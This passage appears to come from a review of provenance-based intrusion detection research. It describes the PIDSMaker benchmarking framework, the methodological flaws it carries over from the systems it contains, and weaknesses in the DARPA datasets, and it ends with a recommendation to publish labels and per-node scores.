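*PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes the framework that grew out of the rebuilding project. It contains eight detectors and 13 prepared DARPA datasets, and uses the same data preparation, labels and scoring code for every detector. Researchers can swap single components, tune all systems in the same way and repeat runs to measure how much the scores vary. This removes many accidental differences between papers and much of the work that Hesford's group could not complete.

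A framework's mistakes also affect every system it contains. PIDSMaker included Velox's fault and the reversed version of ThreaTrace, and it selected saved copies of models by their scores on the test data. R-CAID, one of its eight systems, had no public code, so the developers rebuilt it from the paper alone. The same team created Velox, Orthrus and the labels that PIDSMaker uses. This is a reason to test the systems against other labels as well, though it isn't evidence of bias.

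Shared labels make scores comparable but don't make them correct, and shared code can't fix flaws in the recorded data. Bilot and Pasquier cite work showing that the simulated benign activity in the DARPA data is too easy to recognise as normal and that the attacks are too conspicuous, so a detector that scores best under a fair protocol may still have done so on an easy test.

Public code allowed Moon's group to find the faults and measure their effects. They recommend that researchers also publish the labels and each trained model's score for every node. Anyone who disagrees with a list of malicious nodes could then recalculate the results with another list, without retraining the detector.
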